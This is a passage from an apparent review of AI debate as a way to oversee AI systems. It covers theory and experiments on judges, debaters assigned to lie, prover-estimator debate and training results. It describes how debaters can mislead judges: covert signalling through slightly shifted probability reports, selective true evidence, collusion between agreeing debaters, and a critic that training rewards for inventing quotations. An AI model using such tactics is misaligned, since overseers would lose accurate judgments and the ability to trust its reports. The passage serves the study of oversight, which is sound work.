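A correct verdict is easier to guarantee than Bob's behavior. Kovařík and Carey use the standard result that each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. If honest play can guarantee Alice a win with probability c, she wins at least that often in every equilibrium, and the judge is right at least that often. Kovařík and Carey can therefore require accurate outcomes in every equilibrium without restricting what the losing debater says.

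Even Alice may not be completely honest in every equilibrium. For example, she could add a false remark about Eve's punctuality if the judge ignores it and Bob can't win by exposing it. Strict protocols leave less room for false remarks. In an ordinary debate Bob can say whatever he likes, but in Li and colleagues' game he only calculates a sensitivity and picks a subclaim, so he has almost no opportunity to say anything false.

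### Choosing among correct arguments

The side with the true answer can also have several honest ways to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who chooses among them to serve another aim. In their example, the debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms a view about the cause of the damage, which the debate wasn't meant to settle.

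Alice could do the same. Suppose two sets of genuine log entries each prove Eve's extra 14 months, and one also makes a rival applicant look careless. Alice wins with either set, so the reward for winning doesn't stop her from choosing the one that hurts the rival. *Unexploitable search* raises the same concern about coding and research advice. Many solutions there may satisfy a reward for honesty, and a misaligned system could exploit the choice between them over time.

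Holland and colleagues prove that Alice, one of the debaters, can use her reports to signal to the judge in the doubly-efficient protocol for variable human judgment. She reports a probability at each step, and the protocol has to tolerate small errors because she can only estimate it. She can therefore shift all her reports slightly up to signal one thing and slightly down to signal another. If the shift is small enough, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within 1.5 percentage points of what it would be with perfectly accurate reports. The information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it levels off, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps.

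The proof shows that a hidden signal can exist even when the verdict is correct and the reports are nearly accurate, but it gives little indication of how large the signal would be in practice. Its constants require Δ to be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million steps. A proof with less conservative constants might allow a larger Δ and need fewer steps.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of recent steps. Accidental errors tend to cancel out, but a steady shift in one direction doesn't. When Alice has the correct answer, she wins at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly, but at most 1 time in 150 if her shift is large enough to detect over the window. A longer window makes smaller shifts detectable but requires more work from the judge. The remedy works only if Alice reports numbers that can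 be compared with a correct value. It wouldn't help against her choice of log entries, because both sets are accurate and there is no error to average.

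## Testing the claim with debaters assigned to lie

If a designer can't tell whether a judge and a set of questions meet a proof's conditions, they can test debate experimentally by assigning a debater to each side and counting how often the judge picks the correct answer. In most such experiments, the researchers choose an answer they know is wrong and make one debater defend it.

### Why one debater has to lie

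Suppose a researcher lets Alice and Bob choose their answers to a yes-or-no question about Eve, and both correctly say yes. The judge gets the question right, but the researcher doesn't learn whether a case for "no" would have fooled the judge. Irving and colleagues raised this problem for human debaters, but language models trained to be honest may also both tell the truth. By assigning Bob the wrong answer, the researcher can see how the judge does when a debater tries to mislead.

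An experiment should test Alice against the best liar available, because even if she beats a clumsy liar, a better one might still beat her.

An experiment that requires one debater to defend a falsehood can test only whether honesty is a winning strategy. It doesn't reveal a model's disposition, because "liar" is only an assigned role. In the first of these experiments, the liar was a search program with no beliefs.

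### The 2018 digit experiment

In the game with handwritten digits, the liar could choose pixels but not falsify them. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then kept the judge fixed and let two players choose three pixels each. Each player named a digit at the start, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the six pixels better.

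Before each move, a player's search program explored 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them, so both players could plan for the judge's actual mistakes. The researchers also gave the liar an advantage by trying all nine wrong digits for every image and counting its best result. The player arguing for the true digit still won 88.9% of the time.

In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge's best guess was any of the nine wrong ones. The true side then won much less often:

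| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | True side wins, lie not fixed | True side wins, lie fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the liar has committed to 8, the other debater only needs to show pixels that fit the true digit, 5, better than an 8. Without that commitment, the honest debater has to rule out all nine other digits, and the liar can switch from 8 to 6 halfway through. The order of play also matters more without it. With four pixels and no committed lie, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. Requiring the liar to commit cut that difference from 17 points to 3. Kovařík and Carey treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning, so by their test the version with a committed lie is more trustworthy.

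Even with six pixels and a fixed lie, the liar won 11.1% of the time using only genuine pixels. Most of its wins involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that these wins were due to the rules, which let players reveal pixels from the digit's strokes but not from the dark background. A dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke could have proved that the digit wasn't an 8, but the player defending the true digit couldn't reveal it. Selecting true evidence misleads especially well when the rules exclude the decisive evidence. For example, if Alice and Bob could quote only from Eve's résumé, Bob would win without saying anything false.

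In the game with cats and dogs, each player could say anything, true or false, but reveal only one pixel. Irving and colleagues tried it informally and found lying extremely difficult, though they give no figures. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob, who is arguing for "dog", says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to make up another claim to defend the previous one, and this continues until Alice can refute him by revealing her one pixel.

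### Measuring the advantage of the true side

Most later experiments report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Another measure is the true side's win rate, which is how often the debater defending the correct answer wins. The two measures are equal if every debate has one debater on each side. They can differ when a model argues alone or chooses its own side.

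Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a method rewards honesty. They propose the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the same model has argued for that one. Suppose Alice alone advises the employer. If she truthfully argues that Eve qualifies, the employer believes her with probability 0.8. If she falsely argues the opposite, the employer believes her with probability 0.6. The difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, which is positive, so Alice does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate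 conversations.

To see how the measures can diverge, take a model that chooses the correct answer to 90% of questions when left to itself. In one set-up it advises the judge alone, and the judge always believes it. In the other, two copies of the model debate with assigned sides, and the judge picks the correct answer 75% of the time. Treating these frequencies as probabilities gives:

| | Judge accuracy | True side's win rate | False side's win rate | Agent score difference |
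|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trusts one adviser | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge hears a debate | 75% | 75% | 25% | 1.10 |

The trusting judge is more accurate, but only because the adviser happens to choose well. The adviser would get the same reward for lying, so training on this reward would do nothing to keep it honest. In the debate, defending the correct answer wins three times as often as defending the wrong one. The example is fairly realistic, since Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems.

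When two identical debaters speak simultaneously on assigned sides, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we are scoring. So p(false) = 1 − p(true), and the agent score difference rises and falls with judge accuracy. Accuracy in such debates is therefore a fair measure of how much the rules favor the truth. It is less reliable for comparing a debate with a lone adviser.

### Assigned sides with language models

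In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The stories were about 7,000 tokens long (roughly 5,000 words), and only the debaters could read them. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that human readers had rated the most tempting. They argued for three rounds, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy read them as a judge would and selected the most persuasive.

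The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time:

| | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

They also held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models, and gave each one separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. The ratings work like those in chess, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of games. Models had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive ones. In consultancy, where a single adviser faces no opponent, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helps the judge in debate because each debater has an opponent.

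Verified quotations provided much of the protection. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue, so free argument helped the false side on balance. But quotations didn't always keep judges from being misled. In consultancy, 74% of the human judges' mistakes involved failing to extract key evidence from an adviser on the false side. These advisers often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passages, if it finds them. Human judges still got 12% of debates wrong, and in about two-thirds of these the true side had chosen its quotations badly.

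Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters to produce them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small version of Llama 3 to do this on similar questions. They used pairs of speeches for the same side and favored the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. Half of the pairs taught the model to defend a wrong answer. The judge was still 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the model before this training. Training a lone adviser produced no such gain.

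Arnesen and colleagues then tried to find out how much of the benefit came from refutation, which Irving and colleagues had expected to expose lies. They gave the judge the same kind of evidence in four ways:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, on a randomly assigned side | 68% |
| One adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
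| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge the best evidence for both answers. Letting the debaters respond to each other added only two points, and single-round debates, which allow no response, did as well as two-round debates. The true side won mainly because it had better evidence to show. This is still an advantage for honesty, but it may not carry over to questions where the judge needs someone to explain what is wrong with a convincing argument.

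Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study tested debate on nine sets of questions, covering mathematics, logic, science and images as well as reading comprehension. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated itself before judges of different strengths. Judges were more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. But debate clearly improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other questions, even the weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained nothing from debate.

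On text questions where everyone had the same information, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge less accurate. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The true side had an advantage with every debater the researchers rated, but outside the reading tasks this advantage didn't clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive.

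The same study compared open debate, where the answerer defends its own choice and a critic opposes it, with a lone adviser that also chooses its answer. Judges caught wrong answers far more often in open debate, but they were also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. They were about equally accurate with both methods on most questions, and more accurate with the lone adviser on the reading tasks. As in the example of the trusting judge, a judge who tends to believe a usually correct adviser will score well, but only open debate gave the answerer a strong reason to avoid wrong answers.

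### Debaters who give themselves away

A model assigned a false answer doesn't always defend it seriously. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants sometimes conceded, or hinted that they were wrong, when assigned the incorrect answer. They attribute this to training that encourages honest answers. If Bob concedes to the judge that Eve's logs look genuine, Alice wins, but she hasn't shown that she could beat an opponent who was trying to win.

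Suppose the false side gives itself away in a share k of debates, and the judge always gets those right. If the true side wins a share v of the remaining debates, its measured win rate is

w = k + (1 − k)v.

A measured win rate of 80% could then mean several things:

| False side gives itself away | True side's win rate in the other debates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |

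In the last row, the judge does no better than a coin toss whenever the false side makes an effort. This matters because training would teach the false side to stop conceding. Khan and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a false side that always gave up would produce perfect accuracy. But the method would be useless when neither the experimenter nor the model knew which answer was correct.

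Concessions were rare on questions about long stories, because the stories contain passages that seem to support a tempting wrong answer. On other question sets, including a broad test of academic knowledge, models often couldn't build a persuasive case for the wrong answer and conceded, and changing the prompt didn't fix this. One small change to the consultant's prompt also led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning debaters to win from both sides rather than to maximize judge accuracy, which would reward a debater assigned to lie for failing to persuade the judge. They also advise giving both debaters the same instructions, because telling a model that its answer is wrong makes it more likely to concede.

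The true side's advantage grew when the most persuasive of 16 drafts was selected, which is reassuring because this selection should discard most open concessions. But a model tuned for honesty may still be a mediocre liar. Kenton and colleagues list this limitation and suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, since it relies on the assumption that a model prompted to be untruthful behaves reasonably like one that really is untruthful.

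### Results from 2026

The question remains open with newer models. Other researchers were training debaters with reinforcement learning, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested existing models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. To stop the false side from drifting toward the truth, the rules required each debater to keep a consistent general position. For example, one might have to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed.

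The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. They asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. These are the results for individual human judges and for three of the models, without any beliefs added to the models' prompts:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
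|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who judged debates showed a statistically significant gain, while those who heard a single consultant showed none. But the false side won about 42% of those debates. Among the models, GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were significant, but Claude's decline was not. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate and the false side had more chances to talk them out of correct answers.

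In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate on code and logic problems. Neither debater had to lie, because the critic could agree with the proposer. They scored each judge on how well it recognized both correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over a lone adviser. In the other two, it made no difference. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

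In the unsuccessful pairings, judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. The judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when it heard only the proposer, but in 16–31% when it also heard a critic. A judge that repeats a critic's opinion offers little protection against a critic that lies. As in the earlier experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds.

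Weak judges may also struggle with the adversarial format itself. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge was 6.3 percentage points more accurate with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate with debate. The stronger judges may have learned something from the conflict that the weakest one couldn't.

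In the 2018 digit experiment, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and keep the one that worked. In the later language-model experiments with assigned sides, the liar had less freedom because the researchers chose the false answer it had to defend. The October study acknowledges that its results therefore concern average lies, not the worst ones. A debater that could choose its own answer and had practiced against the same judge might find falsehoods that are much harder to refute.

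## Changing the second debater's task so that both can be honest

In the experiments with assigned sides, one debater always had to defend a falsehood. For both debaters to be honest, the second debater needs a task in which it can do well by telling the truth.

### Paying both debaters for honesty

The simplest change is to pay both debaters whenever both are honest, which Irving and colleagues rejected because it could lead to collusion. Since the employer can't test for honesty directly, suppose that Alice and Bob each get 1 if they agree about Eve and their account is convincing, and otherwise get nothing. The employer has skimmed the résumé, so an agreed "no" convinces 95% of the time. An agreed "yes" depends on unfamiliar server logs and convinces only 80% of the time. The average payments are:

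| | Bob says yes | Bob says no |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says yes | 0.80 each | 0 each |
| Alice says no | 0 each | 0.95 each |

Both kinds of agreement are equilibria, and the false one has the higher payoff. In the original game, Bob could break up a false agreement by switching to "yes", which raised his chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Here, switching would lower his payoff by 0.95. The employer could prevent false agreement by reading the logs, but then there would be no need for a debate.

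*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cooperative format in which both debaters try to inform the judge. In its mathematical model, a debater's payoff is the mutual information between its message and the correct answer, which measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about that answer. This payoff rewards informative messages, which need not be honest. If Bob always said the opposite of the truth, a judge who knew this would learn as much from him as from someone who never lied.

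A designer also can't reward debaters this way without knowing the correct answers. Chen and colleagues therefore used prompts instead of rewards. They asked the debaters to supply missing evidence, accept each other's correct points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. A program checked the debaters' quotations. They tested six pairs of models on finding mistakes in other models' responses, using a score that weights catching mistakes more heavily than avoiding false alarms. Cooperative debate was the only debate format that did better on average than the stronger model of each pair working alone. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model for four of the six pairs, and its debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case.

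In a third format, the two models tried to reach a consensus, and strong models sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker partner. Nobody had trained them to collude, but when this happened, the judge didn't see the disagreement that would have revealed the error.

Chen and colleagues also prove that in one of the equilibria of competitive debate, the debate doesn't help the judge at all. The judge ignores the debaters, so they have no reason to say anything informative, and the judge is therefore right to ignore them. The proof that cooperation does better compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best of cooperative debate, so it doesn't show which format is better in general. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they show only how models respond to cooperative instructions. Training can override such instructions if the reward favors something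 else, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker".

The designer can also keep the debaters' payoffs opposed but make misleading the judge less rewarding. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish a misleading statement when the opponent exposes it, even if the question then stays unanswered. They also suggest replacing wins and losses with graded scores, where Alice gets a score between −1 and 1 and Bob gets its negative. Suppose Bob is losing and would end with −0.2 if he argued fairly. If he misleads the judge, he has a 10% chance of getting 0.5 and a 90% chance of getting −0.6, for an average of −0.49, so he does better to argue fairly. If only winning counted, he would do better to mislead, because a 10% chance of winning is better than none. Even with graded scores, if Bob has to defend the false answer, he gains whenever the judge moves toward it.

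### Estimating instead of opposing

Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob does. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, summarize the protocol and the theory behind it. Alice, the prover, chooses an answer and argues for it. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to oppose her, and only says how likely he thinks each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
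2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can link them, for example by saying that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the main claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
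5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. After a fixed number of levels, a human checks the one claim that is left. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's probability was and whether she predicted the direction.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum. In round k, counting down from d to 0, Alice receives

rᵏ × a × (v − p).

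Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim under discussion, and a is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. In the last round, v is the human's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, answers to the subclaims are drawn at random using Bob's probabilities, and v is 1 if those answers support the main claim. Alice also gets rᵈ⁺¹ at the start if an answer drawn using Bob's first probability matches hers.

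The ratio r is 1/ρ, where ρ is the sensitivity limit from Li and colleagues' game. Since r is less than 1, the stakes rise each round and are highest at the human check.

### What a lie costs the estimator

Alice truthfully answers "yes" and lists Eve's 40 months as separate subclaims. As before, five of them would have to be false to change the conclusion, which gives a sensitivity of 8, so r is 1/8. The debate has one level of subclaims (d = 1), and then a human checks a single month. Bob knows that Alice is right. Depending on what he says, he loses:

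| What Bob does | At the start | On the months | At the human check | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Denies that Eve qualifies, then tells the truth about the months | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Denies it, then says that some five months are false, without saying which | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Denies it, then denies five particular months | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

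If Bob agrees at once that Eve qualifies, Alice gets r² = 1/64 for her correct answer and nothing after that. Bob can deny her the 1/64 by giving "yes" a probability of 0, but Alice then says that his probability is too low, and he has to say something about the months. If he tells the truth about them, he implies that Eve qualifies, which contradicts his first estimate, and he loses 1/8.

If Bob denies the claims for five particular months, his estimates are consistent, because 35 months wouldn't be enough. But Alice picks one of the five, the human reads the log entry, and Bob loses 1. Bob could lie more carefully by saying that the claims for five of the 40 months are false and that they could be any five. He then gives each month's claim a probability of 7/8. When the human confirms whichever month Alice picks, Bob's estimate is off by 1/8, so he loses only 1/8.

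Bob also loses more by telling half-truths. If his first probability is off by e, and Alice plays honestly, he loses at least 1/64 + (7/64)e. Bob always loses something, because Alice is rewarded for being right and the payoffs must sum to zero, but he loses least by telling the truth. A zero-sum reward therefore doesn't by itself force anyone to argue falsely. In ordinary debate with assigned sides, one debater has to argue falsely because the rules also make the debaters defend opposite answers.

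### When the prover's answer is false

Now suppose Eve doesn't qualify but Alice still says "yes". If Bob knows the truth and says so, Alice's answer doesn't match his, so she gets nothing at the start. She can't gain anything later either, because his estimates contain no errors. A correct answer would have earned her 1/64.

Bob can also do well when he doesn't know which subclaim is false. In the earlier example with prime numbers, he knew that at least one of Alice's ten ranges contained a factor, contrary to her claims, but not which one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ranges cover only the numbers up to the square root of N, so exactly one of them contains a factor.

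As the estimator, Bob says that N isn't prime and gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If someone could check the range, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. Saying "too high" would also average 0. Alice can't exploit Bob's uncertainty because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

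If Alice did know, she could pick the range with the factor, say "too high" and gain 0.9. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob may also need access to Alice's thoughts. He expects a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob can't handle. The 2018 paper had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

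For more complicated arguments, the proof shows that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true ones, even if they are wrong. The proof uses a procedure that starts with a uniform guess, looks for a way Alice could exploit the errors, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows only that a strategy of limited size exists for Bob, and training would still have to find it.

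The limit on size also grows very fast with the number of subclaims. For q subclaims, it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10³⁶ for Eve's 40 months. Bob doesn't need such a strategy in Eve's case, because he knows the truth about every month. But when he doesn't know the truth, the guarantee is practical only if Alice uses a few subclaims at a time.

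### What the theorem promises

The theorem about equilibrium uses a version in which one player leads, called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice chooses the strategy that does best against such a response. The theorem has two main conditions, each of which may fail on only a small share of questions:

- Stability: Alice's arguments stay within the sensitivity limit ρ.
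- Provability: Alice can correctly answer the subclaims that she raises.

If each condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, and play is close enough to equilibrium, then

P(Alice's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.

With ε = 0.01 and the values from Eve's case, each condition may fail on at most one question in 6,400, and Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. "Correct" again means correct by human judgment. The probability is an average over a set of questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the answer to any particular one.

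Brown-Cohen and Irving summarize this as "honesty is incentivized at equilibrium". The theorem covers only the accuracy of Alice's answer to the main question, not what either debater says about the subclaims, so it doesn't show that both debaters are honest.

Bob's incentive to be honest is strong on the main question but weaker on the subclaims. In the proof, Alice says "too low" about every true claim, even if Bob has already given it a probability of 1. Against this strategy, Bob can admit that Eve qualifies and then say that five unspecified months are false. He gains 1/8 because his estimates move in the opposite direction from Alice's prediction, and he loses 1/8 when the human checks a month. In total he loses 1/64, the same as if he had told the truth. A designer can penalize this lie by setting r a little lower than 1/ρ. With r = 1/10, for example, Bob would gain 1/10 and then lose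 1/8.

The designer can also use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. If Bob plays well, her payoff can't be much higher than her accuracy multiplied by rᵈ⁺¹. In debates like Eve's, an average payoff of 0.0125 would then mean that Alice is right on about 80% of questions or more, because 0.0125 is 80% of 1/64. But if Bob plays badly, she can get the same payoff with lower accuracy by exploiting his errors. According to the theory, the designer should therefore update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

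### Stable arguments and Barnes's objection

The protocol needs stable arguments. Suppose, for example, that the employer requires an unbroken record of 100 weeks. A single bad week would disqualify Eve, so the argument has a sensitivity of 100. If r is still 1/8, Bob can deny that she qualifies and claim that exactly one week is bad, without saying which. He gives each week a 99% probability of being good, and loses 0.01 when the human confirms that the week Alice picks is good. He would lose 0.016 by telling the truth, so he does better by lying.

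The designer could lower r to 1/100. Bob would lose 0.0001 by telling the truth, 0.01 by lying at first and then telling the truth about the weeks, and 1 by insisting to the end that a particular week was bad. Honesty is again his best choice, but Alice's reward for a correct answer has fallen to 0.0001. With three levels of subclaims instead of one, it would be 1/100⁴, or one hundred-millionth. A reward this small is hard to learn from, because random variation between debates can easily hide it.

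Brown-Cohen and Irving write that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, Alice still can't gain from false answers on average, but she may be unable to defend true ones. They show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Independence matters because ten log entries from one faulty clock may all be wrong together, and a human judge may not notice that they share a clock.

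Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem, praised the mathematics in a comment on the post. But she didn't think people should become much less worried about the problem, and she called the full paper's title, which promised to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. In her view, the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, but then also rejects honest arguments that are long and delicate. Barnes wanted a way to tell those honest arguments from flawed ones, and she said the new protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post.

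Irving agreed with her. When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that fails if one step is wrong. She understood stability to mean that the error in a conclusion must be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The condition with ρ is less strict. It allows a 100-step proof if ρ is at least 100, but the rewards are then so small that training is impractical. The full paper suggests having debaters write mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check, and using the protocol only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

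Irving added that arguments must also be compact and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Otherwise, a mathematical trick can rewrite almost any problem so that it seems to have plenty of independent evidence, but perhaps nobody can answer the rewritten subclaims.

The two therefore agree about what the theorem shows, but it is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks it is easy to find some that don't, and mentions Christiano's example of learning to translate a language without any translated texts. But such cases may be rare. She also thinks the people in her own debate experiments, who ran into the problem, might have avoided it by using more independent lines of evidence.

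Later experiments haven't settled this. According to Irving, they have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained human judges study each question closely, and would ask whether the judges are very reliably right, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Another commenter asked what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias, such as finding every negative claim improbable. Alice could choose subclaims that exploit the bias, so that Bob would have to contradict either the human or himself. Irving accepted that systematic bias can defeat the method. The protocol saves human effort by checking one branch of an argument instead of all of them, but it still reaches the wrong conclusion if people would do so after checking every branch.

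### Training small models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as prover and estimator. They mainly used the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, with a separate copy for each role. The questions were about long passages, and stronger models replaced the human who checks the last claim.

The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover barely changed from the original model and usually earned a negative reward. Runs with three-billion and eight-billion-parameter models did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

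Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is structural and not just a matter of scale. In their view, rewards that favor honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily lead to it through ordinary training. That is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence for it, because they didn't use the protocol's rewards. They treated the estimator as a trusted participant and trained it directly on the correct labels, with a penalty of

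(y − p)²,

where y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, and p is the estimator's probability. This penalty is lowest on average when p is the true probability, so it rewards accurate estimates whatever the prover does. In the real protocol, the estimator gets no such labels and has to learn from a contest in which a human checks only one claim. Guan and Hou's estimator had an easier task and still didn't improve, so the failure probably came from the models' limited abilities or from noisy labels, and not from the incentives of the game.

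The prover also had little chance to learn. It received one update for every five iterations, or about 20 in a run of 100, and training penalized it for moving away from the original model. It hardly changed, so it can't have learned much, although the abstract describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Its incoherent subclaims also violated the theorem's conditions, so the theorem gave no reason to expect accurate answers.

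The experiment does show that a designer can't just apply the protocol to small models and expect the results the theory predicts. The models must first be able to break a claim into relevant parts and judge how likely each part is. Guan and Hou list the size of their models and the shallowness of their debates as limitations, and they didn't test for obfuscated arguments. They recommend starting with subclaims whose truth a program can check, training the estimator on them until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover against it.

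## Training both roles and seeing what the false side learns

Guan and Hou's models barely changed during training, so their runs can't show what a capable debater learns on the false side, but the reward gives a good idea of what to expect. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Alice gives an answer and Bob criticizes it. If Alice's solution is correct and gets six of the judge's eight votes, Bob earns 0.25 for the other two, both of which are mistakes by the judge.

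Reinforcement learning often scores each attempt at a task against the average of several. Suppose Bob tries four responses to the same correct solution:

| Bob's response | Votes for Alice | Bob's reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the solution | 8 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Mentions a harmless skipped step | 8 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Calls the problem ambiguous | 6 | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Invents a quotation from Alice | 4 | 0.50 | +0.31 |

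Training then discourages the honest confirmation and encourages the invented quotation most. If all four responses had left Alice with eight votes, Bob would have earned 0 each time, and training would not have favored any response over the others.

### The DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play this game on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, which were held out from training. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

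Alice and Bob shared one set of weights, and the judge couldn't read their private reasoning. Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without Bob, and again with an answer key in place of the judge. The highest accuracy that Alice reached on the validation problems was:

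| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

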